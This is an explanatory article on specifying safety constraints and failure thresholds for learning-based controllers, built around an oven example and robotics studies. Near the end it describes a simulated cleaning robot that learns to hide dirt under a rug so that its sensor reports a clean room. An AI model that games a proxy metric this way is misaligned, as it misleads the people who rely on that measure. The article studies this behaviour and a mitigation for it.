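# Specifying safety constraints and failure thresholds in safe learning for control systems

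## What it means for a learning controller to be safe

Safe learning for control is the study of controllers that improve from data while the machine they run stays within given limits. It joins two older traditions, control theory and reinforcement learning, which *Safe Learning in Robotics* (Brunke, Greeff and colleagues, 2021) compares. Control theory starts from a mathematical model of the machine and gives guarantees for known operating conditions. Reinforcement learning starts from data, so it adapts more easily to new conditions but usually offers no such guarantee. According to *Beyond Terminal Constraints* (2026), learning-based controllers still often lack formal guarantees and can behave unsafely both in training and in use.

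Any guarantee must specify what it covers. Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023) point out in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* that this can be hard to do for a learned component. An acceptable error rate is fairly easy to name for a program that detects objects in images, but for a controller, engineers have to translate the safety requirement into reward signals that a learning algorithm can use.

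### The control loop

In *Survey on safe robot control via learning*, El Mabsout (2022) gives the example of an oven with a temperature sensor and an electric heater. The oven's temperature must never exceed 400 °F, because greater heat could damage the components inside.

The *state* is the set of quantities that describe the system at one moment. Here it is the temperature T and, in a more detailed model, its rate of change. The *input* u is whatever the controller can set, here the heater power, from 0 (off) to 1 (full). The *policy*, or controller, is the rule that chooses the input based on the state. A *disturbance* is an influence on the state that the controller does not set, such as an open door or a drop in the mains voltage. In each cycle, the sensor measures the state, the policy chooses an input, and the input and the disturbance together produce the next state.

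El Mabsout models the oven with Newton's law of cooling. At a fixed heater power the temperature drifts toward a resting value, and the drift slows as the gap closes:

dT/dt = −k (T − T_rest), with T_rest = T_off + u (T_on − T_off).

T_off is the resting temperature with the heater off, T_on is the resting temperature at full power, and k is the rate at which the oven approaches its resting temperature. Suppose these are 70 °F, 500 °F and 0.1 per minute. A constant power of about 0.30 then brings the oven to 200 °F and holds it there. Full power takes a cold oven past 400 °F in about fifteen minutes.

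### What a controller learns from data

In practice nobody knows k exactly, and a full tray changes it. Brunke and colleagues divide the problem into a model of the system, a cost function that expresses the task, and a set of safety constraints. Engineers may know part of any of these beforehand and have to learn the rest from data. They can then use the data to change the policy or to change a safety filter, which passes the policy's action if it is safe and alters it otherwise.

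A common statistical model for the unknown part is the *Gaussian process*. It uses a limited number of noisy measurements to predict a function's value at every other point, with an uncertainty that typically grows with distance from the measured points. Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues (2017), in *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems*, apply it to a quadrotor, a drone with four rotors. They subtract the motion that their model predicts from the motion they observe, treat the remainder as a measurement of the disturbance, and compute a range that probably contains the disturbance at each state. For the oven, two trials at powers of 0.3 and 0.4 might end at 199 and 242 °F. The model might then predict 285 ± 10 °F for a power of 0.5 and 370 ± 90 °F for 0.8. A cautious experimenter would try 0.5 next, and tuning methods such as SafeOpt automate this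 kind of choice.

The ranges are reliable only if the assumptions behind them hold. Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees*, write that their kind of safe learning is impossible without assumptions. Theirs include limits on how abruptly the system can respond, and a statistical model whose ranges contain the true behaviour everywhere with probability at least 1 − δ, for a small δ that the designer chooses.

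*Reinforcement learning* improves the policy itself by trial. At each step the policy picks an action, the system moves to a new state, and the algorithm receives a number, the reward. The goal is a policy with the highest expected total reward, usually with later rewards counted for less. The oven's reward could be one point for every minute within ten degrees of 200 °F. Designers can record danger as a negative reward or as a separate number, the cost, such as 1 for every minute above 400 °F. Bista (2026), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, argues for the separate cost. If a collision only subtracts 100 points from the reward, a policy that collides can still score higher than a safe one by earning more elsewhere. With a separate cost, the designer can ask for the highest reward among policies whose expected total cost stays below a limit.

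### Why trial and error breaks equipment

Reinforcement learning finds good actions partly by trying bad ones. Berkenkamp and colleagues note that the algorithms deliver optimal policies only in the long term, and that the policies along the way may break the system or harm its surroundings. In the oven example, an algorithm with no data on full power would have reason to try it, and after fifteen minutes the oven would be too hot.

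In *The Open Ant*, Lupu, Spieler and colleagues (2026) describe a physical four-legged robot, with about $2,200 of parts, that learns to walk in roughly an hour. They designed it to tolerate random exploration, but repeated impacts still wore holes in its feet, and a leg broke in the middle of a learning run. They repaired the leg within ten minutes. They also shortened the opening phase of purely random actions from 5,000 steps to 2,000 (about four minutes), partly because such actions could damage the robot.

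A controller that learns from an accident can only prevent later ones. In *Scaling Online Exploration for Robot Agents*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) let an AI coding agent write and test control programs on real robots. After a mobile robot hit a cabinet, the agent added a check for free space before every turn of the base. With a faster or heavier machine there may be no next attempt, since, as Fisac and colleagues note, a crash can end the learning process. Earlier experimenters kept a trained pilot ready to take over a helicopter, or flew a quadrotor inside a safety net. Fisac and colleagues instead let a computed safe action override the learned policy where necessary, and their quadrotor learned to follow a vertical path close to the ground without crashing.

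### Failure set, safety function, threshold and margin

The *failure set* contains the states that the system must never enter. For the oven, it is every state with T above 400 °F. Kushwaha and Biron (2025), in *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions*, define a system as safe if, starting from an allowed state, it never enters the failure set.

An algorithm also needs to know how close the system is to failure. Engineers therefore describe the failure set with a *safety function* g, which is zero or positive where the system is safe and negative where it has failed. For the oven,

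g(T) = 400 − T.

The function g equals 50 at 350 °F and −10 at 410 °F. At exactly 400 °F it equals 0, which still counts as safe. The *threshold* is the value at which the measured quantity passes from acceptable to failed, here 400 °F. The *margin* is the distance remaining to the threshold, here the value of g. Some authors, including Brunke and colleagues, write the condition with the opposite sign, so that negative values are safe.

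Fisac and colleagues use a function of this kind for robots. They note that one always exists if the safe region includes its own boundary, because the distance to the boundary, positive inside the region and negative outside, is such a function. They score a whole run by the function's lowest value during that run. A bake that peaks at 385 °F scores 15, while one that touches 405 °F for one second scores −5 and is a failure, however well the rest of it went.

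A positive margin means that the system is not failing now, but failure may already be unavoidable. For example, if the heating element is still glowing when the oven reaches 399 °F, there may be no control input that keeps the oven's temperature below the threshold. Control theorists therefore also study the viability kernel, the set of states from which failure can still be avoided.

### Stability is a different requirement

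El Mabsout's second meaning of safety for the same oven is *stability*, which means that the temperature eventually settles at the desired 200 °F. The usual proof uses a Lyapunov function, a quantity that is zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and falls as the system runs. For the oven, the distance |T − 200| works.

Neither stability nor staying within a safety limit implies the other. A controller that holds full power until 420 °F, then drops to 0.30 and lets the oven cool to 200 °F, is stable but breaks the limit. A controller that keeps the oven swinging between 150 and 390 °F stays within the limit but never settles. *Safe Learning Control with Optimality and Stability Guarantees* (2025) shows the same difference in a simulation of balancing an inverted pendulum within limits on its angle and speed. Under an unknown disturbance, ordinary reinforcement learning stabilised the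 pendulum but broke the angle limit while learning.

Berkenkamp and colleagues nevertheless define safety as stability. Their limit is the edge of the *region of attraction*, a set of states in which a system that starts there under a given policy stays there and converges to its target. Unlike the oven's 400 °F limit, which its components fix before any learning begins, this edge depends on the policy as well as the machine, so every change of policy can move it, and nobody knows beforehand where it is. The definition suits machines that must stay upright, such as El Mabsout's example of a Segway-like robot, on which an unstable controller can throw the rider.

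### Choices inside a specification

Two engineers could adopt the same oven limit, "never above 400 °F", and build different tests, partly because they must decide what to measure. The oven's sensor reads the temperature at one point, and the part most likely to burn may be somewhere else. In *Safe Learning for Contact-Rich Robot Tasks*, Zhang, Dai and colleagues (2025) find several complementary notions of safety in use for robots that press, grind or insert parts. Limits on contact force alone can apply to its size, its rate of change and its impulse (force accumulated over time), and a fragile surface may need tighter limits than the rest of the workpiece.

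The failure threshold depends on the hardware. Lupu and colleagues put a heavy load on two versions of their robot for an hour, so that the joints stalled while the motors kept pushing. In the cheaper version, a motor reached its cutoff of 72 °C and shut down after about half an hour. The stronger version's motors have a cutoff of 80 °C and kept running. A reading of 75 °C therefore counts as a failure only on the cheaper version.

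El Mabsout also gives a looser rule for the oven, which requires the temperature to fall below 400 °F within one second of exceeding it and then stay below it for at least ten seconds. This rule limits the time spent at dangerous temperatures but permits brief excursions, so it suits a component that fails from sustained heat but would be useless for one that melts as soon as the temperature reaches the limit.

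Brunke and colleagues classify constraints by how strictly they must be met. Hard constraints must hold at every step, probabilistic constraints must hold with a stated probability, and soft constraints only discourage violations or limit their expected total. A probabilistic constraint must also specify the period its probability covers. Brunke and colleagues state theirs for each time step, while *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a requirement that the system stay in its safe set for the entire period with probability at least 1 − δ. A small risk at each step can become a much larger risk over the whole period. If the oven has a 0.1% chance of exceeding 400 °F in any given minute, its chance of doing so at least once during an hour-long bake can be as high as 6%.

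The last decision is whether the limit applies during learning or only to the finished controller. Brunke and colleagues want guarantees for both. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies the limit during learning, but only to an average. Every policy that runs on the system must keep its expected total cost within the limit, though a single run may exceed it. With a cost of 1 per minute above 400 °F and a limit of 1, a controller that overheats the oven for fifty minutes in one bake out of fifty complies. *SB-TRPO* (2025) requires only that the finished policy never visit an unsafe state, and assumes that training takes place in simulation or in a controlled setting where violations do no harm.

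Training in simulation protects the equipment, but the result depends on how faithful the simulator is. When Lupu and colleagues transferred a sample of walking policies from simulation to their robot, the policy that had performed best in simulation ranked only sixth. Only performance suffered in this case, but safety results from a simulator also depend on how well it matches reality.

Suppose now that an oven's manufacturer and a researcher who trains its controller both call the oven safe. They could have these specifications in mind:

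| Choice | Manufacturer | Researcher |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity | Temperature of the hottest component | Air temperature at the sensor |
| Threshold | 400 °F | 400 °F |
| Period | Whole service life, no excursions | One bake, excursions under one second allowed |
| Probability | No failures under any rated operating condition | At most one failed bake in 100 |
| Phase | From the first time anyone switches it on | Finished controller only |

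If an oven overheats on nine bakes during training and its finished controller then fails on one bake in 200, the oven meets the researcher's specification but violates the manufacturer's.

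## Writing a requirement as a safety function and a threshold

An engineer usually starts with a requirement in words, such as "the oven must not overheat", and has to turn it into a function that an algorithm can compute from measurements. This means choosing a quantity to measure, the threshold at which it becomes unacceptable, and a way to score a whole trial.

The oven's function, g(T) = 400 − T, expresses an upper limit, and each bake is scored by the function's lowest value. A limit that applies in both directions uses an absolute value. If a motor must not draw more than 20 amperes in either direction, g(I) = 20 − |I|. A limit on contact force takes the same form, with newtons in place of amperes.

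For controller tuning, *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig, 2016) writes each requirement as g(a) ≥ 0, where a stands for the controller's adjustable parameters. The function g is unknown beforehand, and each trial gives one noisy measurement of it. For a robot near an obstacle, g(a) can be the smallest distance to the obstacle during the trial. Any numerical limit fits this form, because adding or subtracting a constant moves the threshold to zero.

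### Physical limits, performance floors and crash labels

Suppose an algorithm is looking for the highest constant heater power that keeps the oven below its limit. The two earlier trials, at powers of 0.3 and 0.4, left margins of 201 and 158 degrees, so the margin shrank by 43 degrees when the power rose by 0.1. If that trend continues, the margin reaches zero at a power of about 0.77. The algorithm can therefore estimate the boundary without overheating the oven.

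Now suppose the experimenter records only whether the oven overheated. Both trials get the label "safe", so any boundary above 0.4 fits the data. If the algorithm repeatedly tests the middle of the remaining range, it needs six more trials to locate the boundary to within 0.01, and two of them overheat the oven.

Signed margins also remain useful when the limit changes. If the manufacturer lowers it to 390 °F, the experimenter can subtract ten degrees from every recorded margin. With only a label of "safe at 400", the experimenter could not tell whether the trial was safe at 390. *AnySafe* (2025) applies this idea to robots with cameras. It describes failure by a similarity score and sets the size of the failure set with a calibrated threshold on that score, so an operator can change the constraint while the robot is in use.

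Safe/unsafe labels are still common because for many kinds of failure nobody can measure the distance to failure. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues, 2025) studies a robot arm that has to lift an open bag of sweets without spilling them. A person can easily mark a camera image as "spilled" or "not spilled", but would struggle to say how close each image is to a spill. A classifier trained on such labels produces a function that has the correct sign but jumps at the boundary and is nearly flat elsewhere. A safety filter that uses this function cannot distinguish a slightly risky action from a harmless one until the system is about to fail.

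Nakamura and colleagues kept the labels but added a training penalty that makes the function change gradually between safe and failed examples. In a simulated driving task, this cut the largest jump in a single time step from 1.2 to 0.17, with about the same classification accuracy. They also ran 60 trials of each method on the real arm. Without a filter, the robot spilled the sweets in 62% of trials. Filters built on either function prevented every spill, but the robot completed the lift in 38% of trials with the jumping function and 80% with the gradual one. The gradual function's values still have no physical unit, because they come from the training penalty rather than a measured distance.

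A label may also identify a failure only after it happens, too late to prevent it. In *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025), Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy count a pouring trial as a failure when more than five grains of rice have visibly left an opaque bottle. A camera can detect the spilled rice but cannot show beforehand whether the bottle is full. In 50 trials with a full bottle, a model that used only the camera gave a spill probability below 20% to more than half of the movements that then caused a spill. The model made that mistake once when it also used a touch sensor on the robot's finger.

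A *performance floor* is a limit on how well the controller does its task. *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (Stenger, Brunzema et al., 2026) explains that tuning needs only a number computed from each trial, such as a weighted average of position errors and control effort. A floor requires this number to stay acceptable. Checking it takes no extra measurements, because the algorithm already optimizes the same number.

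| | Physical limit | Performance floor | Crash label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example for one bake | Highest temperature at most 400 °F | Average error at most 10 °F | No component burned |
| Result of one trial | Degrees left before the limit | Distance from the worst acceptable score | Yes or no |
| Warning before failure | Yes, if the measured quantity causes the harm | Only of dangers that worsen the score | None |

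### Good performance can hide danger

Two controllers are each required to hold an oven at 380 °F for an hour, with an average error of at most ten degrees. The first holds 370 °F throughout, so its average error is ten degrees. The second holds 380 °F for 58 minutes and 410 °F for two minutes, so its average error is one degree. Both meet the requirement, but the second scores much better, so an algorithm that maximises performance will select it even though it overheated the oven.

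High-gain controllers, which respond strongly to small errors, often track a target closely on average but overshoot it or call for more than the hardware can supply. For example, an oven controller that adds 2% of full heater power for each degree of error calls for twice full power when the oven is 100 degrees too cold.

Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig encountered the problem on a quadrotor while extending SafeOpt, a tuning algorithm that tries only parameters its model predicts to be safe. The original version's only safety requirement was a minimum performance score. In one experiment, the drone had to move one metre sideways, and its score combined errors in position, speed, tilt and rotation with control effort. The minimum score was a sufficient requirement for this task, and none of the 30 flights fell below it.

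They then tuned a different controller on the same manoeuvre and scored it only by its position error. Under this score the floor admitted very aggressive settings, which amplify measurement noise, and the experiment ended with a serious crash. Berkenkamp and colleagues conclude that position error does not capture safety in the way that the earlier, broader score did. They therefore added a separate function,

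g₂(a) = 0.5 − (highest rotation speed during the flight, in radians per second),

because a quadrotor that oscillates around its target rotates quickly. With this second constraint, the algorithm tried settings with more damping instead of ever more aggressive ones, and it stayed within the limits.

A performance floor can still be a sensible requirement alongside a physical limit. When the same quadrotor flew in a circle, Berkenkamp and colleagues required a position error of at most 0.2 metres and a rotation speed of at most 0.5 radians per second. The algorithm raised the flying speed from 1 to 1.8 metres per second. Above that speed the quadrotor could not follow the circle closely enough, so the search ended because of the performance floor rather than the rotation limit.

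### Requirements that involve time

"Never above 400 °F" concerns each moment separately. "If the oven rises above 380 °F, it must cool down within five minutes" relates different moments to one another, and engineers can write such rules in *signal temporal logic* (STL), a formal language for measured signals. Its basic statements are inequalities such as T ≤ 400, which "and", "or", "not" and time operators combine. *Tractable Reinforcement Learning for Full Class of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) gives the standard definitions, which come to this for a statement φ and a time window from a to b:

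- *Always*, written □[a,b] φ, means that φ holds at every moment in the window.
- *Eventually*, written ◇[a,b] φ, means that φ holds at one or more moments in the window.

The window starts when the rule applies, so ◇[0,5] φ means "φ holds at some point within the next five minutes". "Always φ" is equivalent to "not eventually not φ".

STL also has a numerical score, the *robustness*, which extends the idea of a margin to a whole formula. *Quantitative Monitoring of Signal First-Order Logic* (Chalupa, Henzinger and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a signed distance to violation. An inequality such as T ≤ 400 has the score 400 − T. "Not" reverses the sign, "and" takes the smaller of two scores, and "or" takes the larger. "Always" takes the lowest score in its window, and "eventually" takes the highest. The signal satisfies the formula if the final score is positive and violates it if the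 score is negative. *Efficient Robust Monitoring for STL* (Donzé, Ferrère and Maler) gives an algorithm that computes the robustness in time proportional to the length of the recording.

Suppose that the oven's sensor gives these readings:

| Minute | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature (°F) | 370 | 385 | 392 | 388 | 378 |
| 400 − T | 30 | 15 | 8 | 12 | 22 |
| 380 − T | 10 | −5 | −12 | −8 | 2 |

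For "always below 400", the robustness is the lowest value in the third row, 8 degrees. The cooling rule reads

□ (T > 380 → ◇[0,5] T ≤ 380).

The first reading above 380 °F is at minute 1 and the next reading at or below 380 °F is at minute 4, so the excursion ends after three minutes and the rule holds. The rule's robustness is 2, because the oven gets only two degrees below 380 °F. This number is in degrees, although the rule limits time. An excursion that ended after one minute, again with a reading of 378 °F, would also have a robustness of 2. An engineer who wants to know how much time was left has to calculate that separately.

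Both results also depend on how the temperature changed between readings. If it changed linearly, it was above 380 °F for slightly longer, about 3.1 minutes. If it peaked between two readings, the true margin below 400 °F was less than 8 degrees.

A monitor can neither prove nor refute some requirements from a finite recording. One example is El Mabsout's stability requirement for the oven, "eventually, always within ten degrees of 200 °F", which has no time limit. After the recording ends, the oven might still settle or leave the range again. Adding time limits to both "eventually" and "always" makes the requirement testable.

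Plain STL also cannot express some requirements, such as a limit on cumulative time. A component that ages with every minute above 380 °F needs such a limit, and *Cumulative-Time Signal Temporal Logic* (2025) adds an operator that counts the time steps at which a condition holds and compares the count with a threshold. The recording above has three steps above 380 °F, so it would satisfy a limit of three minutes per bake and break a limit of two. Another rule might require the oven to return to whatever temperature it had before someone opened the door. Chalupa and colleagues use a richer language for rules like this, which depend on an earlier value.

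Writing such formulas takes training, so researchers now use language models to translate them from ordinary sentences. *ReasonSTL* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2026) adapts open models that a company can run itself, so it doesn't have to send confidential requirements to an outside service. Checking the translation is harder. "The oven must cool below 380 °F within five minutes" could mean that one reading below 380 °F is enough, or that the oven must also stay below 380 °F. Both versions are valid formulas, but a bake that dips to 379 °F and climbs back to 395 °F satisfies only the first. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) addresses this checking problem in a related logic. Its language models generate an explanation of which part of the sentence each part of the formula represents, and a separate tool draws the formula as a timeline, so engineers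 without training in logic can look for mistakes.

### Combining degrees and amperes

Suppose the oven's heater has a current limit of 20 amperes. When the temperature is 392 °F and the current is 18 amperes, the margins are 8 degrees and 2 amperes. The robustness of "temperature and current both within limits" is the smaller number, 2, which suggests that the current is the more urgent problem. If the engineer records the same current in milliamperes, its margin becomes 2,000, the robustness becomes 8, and the temperature seems more urgent.

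Chalupa and colleagues point out that a score which mixes units in this way has no direct physical meaning, and they recommend dividing each quantity by its known operating range. *Arithmetic-Geometric Mean Robustness for Control from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2019) gives the example of a robot that must keep its position above 5, on a scale from 0 to 10, and its battery above 30%. At position 6, the combined score is 1 for every whole battery percentage from 31 to 100, so it does not show that the battery is running down. Dividing by the ranges makes the position margin 0.1 and the battery margin at 31% 0.01, so the battery then determines the score.

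The engineer still has to judge which scale to use, and the choice can change which signal is closer to its limit. If the margins are divided by the working ranges, 70 to 400 °F for the oven and 0 to 20 amperes for the heater, they are 0.02 and 0.10, and the temperature is closer. If they are divided by the sensors' errors, say 3 °F and 1 ampere, they are 2.7 and 2, and the current is closer. *Requirement falsification for cyber-physical systems using generative models* (2023) similarly notes that the signal with the lower scaled score is not necessarily closer to failure in absolute terms.

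Scaling a score by a positive number never changes its sign, so it cannot turn a failed test into a passed one. But scaling does matter when an algorithm uses the score to decide what to improve. Berkenkamp and colleagues avoid part of this problem by keeping their constraints as separate functions, each with its own unit. But their algorithm still chooses its next trial by comparing uncertainty across all the functions, so they suggest scaling the data or the uncertainties.

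### Where threshold numbers come from

The simplest source of a threshold is a hardware limit, such as a motor's cutoff temperature, a cable's current rating or a part's melting point. A limit on contact between a robot and a person has to come from data on how much force hurts or injures people, and the hand and the face tolerate different amounts.

The current standard for industrial robots is ISO 10218. ISO (2025) published the third edition of its first part, on the robots themselves, in February 2025. According to iTeh's *Robotics — Safety requirements*, that part covers power and force limiting, as well as speed and separation monitoring, which adjusts the robot's motion to its distance from people. The second part, also from ISO (2025), covers complete robot applications and work cells, and excludes underwater, military and space robots, among others. IBF Solutions reports that the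 second part now contains the material of ISO/TS 15066, the earlier specification for robots that share a workspace with people. Robots that rely on force limiting usually work without a fence, so contact can occur, and the force threshold protects people in place of the fence.

Other standards set a numerical limit on how often a safety function may fail. IEC 61508, a general standard for functional safety, uses the *probability of failure on demand*, which Bensalem and colleagues define as the expected probability that a system fails on a randomly chosen occasion when it has to act. If 10,000 ovens each need their emergency cut-out once a year, and the cut-out has a probability of failure on demand of 1 in 1,000, about ten ovens a year will overheat. This number sets how reliably the cut-out must work, but someone still has to choose the temperature at which it acts.

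If that person chooses badly, the oven can burn a component even when every part works as designed. Bensalem and colleagues explain that ISO 21448 addresses such hazards, which arise from limited performance or an incomplete specification rather than a malfunction. They also find that current standards give only high-level principles for learned components and leave the concrete methods open to interpretation.

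When no table gives a number, engineers use judgement. Berkenkamp and colleagues took fast rotation as a sign of an unstable quadrotor and set the limit at 0.5 radians per second. The manoeuvre was difficult to fly below about 0.4, so a stricter limit would have ruled it out. When experts cannot name a number, an algorithm may have to learn it from their reactions or from past failures.

### Margins for sensor error and delay

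To keep the component at or below 400 °F, the controller needs a lower limit on the sensor reading, to allow for error and delay. Suppose that the oven's sensor can be wrong by 3 degrees and that its reading is half a minute old. With the values used earlier, full power heats the oven by at most 11 degrees per minute once it has passed 390 °F, or 5.5 degrees in half a minute. The controller therefore has to keep the reading at or below 400 − 3 − 5.5 = 391.5 °F. The bake in the table peaked at a reading of 392 °F, so its 8-degree margin was half a degree too small to rule out a violation.

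The quadrotor's safety margin was even smaller. The manoeuvre needed a rotation speed of about 0.4, so typical values of g₂ were below 0.1, and Berkenkamp and colleagues assumed measurement noise with a standard deviation of 0.1.

If the safety function is a learned model, its errors also need a margin. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) describes a result in which the true system stays safe if the filter keeps a distance from the unsafe set proportional to the learned model's error. That error is often unknown, and engineers then choose the margin by experiment. *Neural Integral Control Barrier Functions for Agile Collision Avoidance* (2026) does this for a vehicle at racing speed. A network scores each state, and the vehicle must keep the score at or above 0.2 instead of zero. This was the smallest tested value at which the network classified none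 of the unsafe states held back from training as safe. The test does not rule out errors on states outside that sample.

Kim and colleagues show how a poor sensor makes a robot stop unnecessarily more often. They used 50 recorded spills to set the predicted spill probability at which their pouring robot must stop, aiming to miss at most 12% of spills. The camera-only model needed a limit of 0.02, while the model with a touch sensor could use 0.24. In new trials with a full bottle, both versions poured in 14% of trials, close to the 12% target. With an empty bottle, where pouring was harmless, the robot with the touch sensor poured in 60% of trials and the camera-only robot in 18%. The method assumes that new trials resemble the recorded ones.

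### When the limit holds and the harm still occurs

Controllers often act on a *proxy*, a measurable quantity that stands in for the harm. The oven's air temperature is a proxy, and a limit on it protects a component elsewhere in the oven only while the two temperatures rise together.

Kim and colleagues tested what happens when a controller cannot observe the quantity it must limit. Their robot held a pan of wax over a hotplate and had to lift it before the wax passed 72 °C. They trained one safety filter on colour and infrared images, and another on colour images alone, which show little until the wax has begun to melt. The filter with infrared lifted the pan in all 20 trials, while the colour-only filter left it on the hotplate in 17 of 20. A third filter also used only colour images in operation, but during training its model had learned to predict the infrared image. It lifted the pan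 every time, though often earlier than necessary. The infrared limit was itself a proxy because it applied to the average brightness of the wax region, which can stay within the limit even when one spot is too hot.

In a simulated version of the task, a vehicle heats up inside a hot zone, but the colour image shows the damage only after the vehicle leaves. The filter that used only colour images learned to keep the vehicle inside the zone. The images therefore never showed a burn, and the filter classified the system as safe even as the heat passed the true limit. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (2025) states more generally that a filter learned from images can offer assurance only with respect to the data used to train its world model and failure classifier.

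In *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, Osei (2026) built a small simulation in which the gap between proxy and goal is known exactly. A cleaning robot moves on a grid of 25 cells. Four cells contain dirt and one contains a disposal bin. The robot can carry dirt to the bin, one unit at a time, or hide it under a rug. A cheap sensor counts the cells that do not look dirty, and its highest reading is 24. The true score counts the units of dirt that reach the bin.

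Osei first compared two hand-written policies on 20 random layouts. The sensor could hardly distinguish them, with average readings of 24.0 for the policy that hid dirt and 23.9 for the policy that delivered it. Their true scores were 0 and 3.6, respectively.

Osei then trained a robot on one fixed layout for 500 episodes of 40 steps, using only the sensor's readings and a bonus for moving toward dirt or the bin. For a second robot, Osei added a cost of 1 each time it hid dirt and a further 1 if it finished an episode still carrying some, and subtracted twice this cost from the reward. That robot trained for 800 episodes and also learned from 20 recorded episodes of honest cleaning. The final policies did as follows:

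| | Sensor reading (of 24) | Dirt delivered (of 4) | Times it hid dirt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the sensor alone | 23 | 0 | 2 |
| Trained with the added cost | 23 | 2 | 0 |

In this simulation, the rise in the sensor reading always equals the dirt delivered plus the cost. A strict cap on the cost would therefore guarantee a minimum amount of real cleaning for any given rise, but Osei did not train a robot under such a cap. For the second robot, Osei reports a rise of 3, with 2 units of dirt delivered and a cost of 1. This robot never hid dirt, so the cost of 1 means that it ended the run with a unit it had picked up but not delivered, although Osei describes the policy as free of this fault. For the first robot, Osei reports a rise of 2, but the starting reading of 20 and final reading of 23 imply a rise of 3.

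The added cost also does not explain all of the improvement. In an earlier version, the training program gradually overwrote the recorded examples of genuine cleaning, and the robot's true score fell back toward that of the robot without the cost. Osei could define the cost only because the simulation records every use of the rug, which the robot's sensor cannot detect.

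## From failure states to states that can still be saved

A controller that only avoids the failure set can act too late. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a car heading toward a cliff. The controller has to brake long before the edge, while everything still looks normal.

The oven has the same problem if its heating element stores heat. Let r be the number of degrees by which the oven will warm during the next minute, and let u be the heater setting, from 0 to 1. Each minute,

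T_next = T + r

r_next = r/2 + 4u.

Each minute, the heating rate halves, and then the heater adds at most 4 degrees per minute to it. To keep the arithmetic simple, the example assumes that the oven loses no heat to the room, so it never cools.

Suppose that the oven is at 390 °F with r = 8, and the controller switches the heater off:

| Minute | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature T (°F) | 390 | 398 | 402 | 404 | 405 |
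| Heating rate r | 8 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| g = 400 − T | 10 | 2 | −2 | −4 | −5 |

The remaining rise is 8 + 4 + 2 + 1 + …, which adds up to 2r = 16 degrees, so the temperature approaches 406 °F. Any other heater setting would make it hotter. At minute 0 the safety function g still gave a margin of ten degrees, but the controller could no longer keep the oven within its limit.

### The viability kernel

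The *viability kernel* is the set of states from which some control can avoid failure forever. *A Learnable Safety Measure* (Heim, von Rohr and colleagues, 2019) illustrates it with a toy spaceship that hovers above the ground at one of four heights, labelled states 1 to 4 from the top, or has crashed, which is state 5. Gravity grows stronger near the ground, and at each step the ship can fall freely or use one of two thrust levels. From states 1, 2 and 3 it can stay in the air forever, so these form the viability kernel. In state 4 it is still in the air, but every action leads to a crash. State 3 is viable, though only one of the three actions is safe there and the ship can never climb back up.

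For the oven, the final temperature with the heater off is T + 2r. The state can therefore be saved exactly when

b = 400 − T − 2r

is zero or positive. Like g, b is a number of degrees, but it subtracts the heat that is still on its way. At 390 °F with r = 8, g is 10 and b is −6.

The threshold in g carries over to b, so moving it by ten degrees moves the edge of the whole safe set by ten degrees. At full power the heating rate settles at 8 degrees per minute, and with a limit of 400 °F the controller must switch off by 384 °F. With a limit of 390 °F, it must switch off by 374 °F. A single state, 380 °F with r = 6, can be lost, savable or comfortable depending on the limit:

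| Limit | b | Situation |
|---|---|---|
| 390 °F | −2 | Lost: the oven will reach at least 392 °F |
| 400 °F | 8 | One minute at full power uses up the whole margin |
| 410 °F | 18 | Two minutes at full power leave 2 degrees |

Moving the failure threshold does not always move the edge of the safe set. In a continuous version of the spaceship, Heim and colleagues measure position downward from 0 and place the crash at 2. With their parameters, gravity exceeds full thrust once the ship sinks past about 0.56. Moving the crash threshold from 2 to 3 would prolong the fall but save no additional states, so a larger safe set for this ship requires a stronger engine.

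### Hamilton-Jacobi reachability

The viability kernel assumes that the controller's input alone determines what happens next. *Hamilton-Jacobi reachability* adds a disturbance and treats safety as a game between two players. Fisac and colleagues score each run by its lowest g. The controller tries to raise this score and the disturbance tries to lower it, within a range that the designer assumes. The value of a state, V, is the score when both play as well as possible:

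V = the lowest g of the run, under the best control and the worst disturbance.

If V is zero or positive, the controller can keep the system out of the failure set however the disturbance varies within its range. The name comes from the partial differential equation that engineers solve to find V.

Without a disturbance, the oven's best control is to switch off, and g then falls toward b, so V equals b. Suppose a neighbouring oven can raise the heating rate by up to 0.25 degrees per minute every minute. Then b can fall by 0.5 each minute even with the heater off. Because this oven never cools, no state can be kept safe indefinitely, so the safe set for an unlimited period is empty. The safe set for a one-hour bake is not empty, because an oven that starts with b = 30 and keeps its heater off still has b ≥ 0 at the end.

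Solving the equation usually means computing V on a grid of states, and the grid grows very quickly with the number of state variables. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021), in *Predictive control barrier functions*, put the limit for exact designs of this kind at three or four dimensions. The quadrotor model of Fisac and colleagues had two dimensions, altitude and vertical speed, so they could store V in a table and look it up during flight.

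### Control barrier functions

A *control barrier function* is a function of the state whose value the controller keeps from falling below zero by restricting its input at each moment. In the discrete-time form that Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *CBF-RL*, use, the function may lose at most a fixed fraction of its value in each step. With γ for that fraction, the condition on the oven is

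b_next ≥ (1 − γ) b, with γ between 0 and 1.

The two rules of the oven give the next value of b:

b_next = 400 − (T + r) − 2(r/2 + 4u) = b − 8u.

So b falls by 8u each minute, and the condition becomes

u ≤ γb/8.

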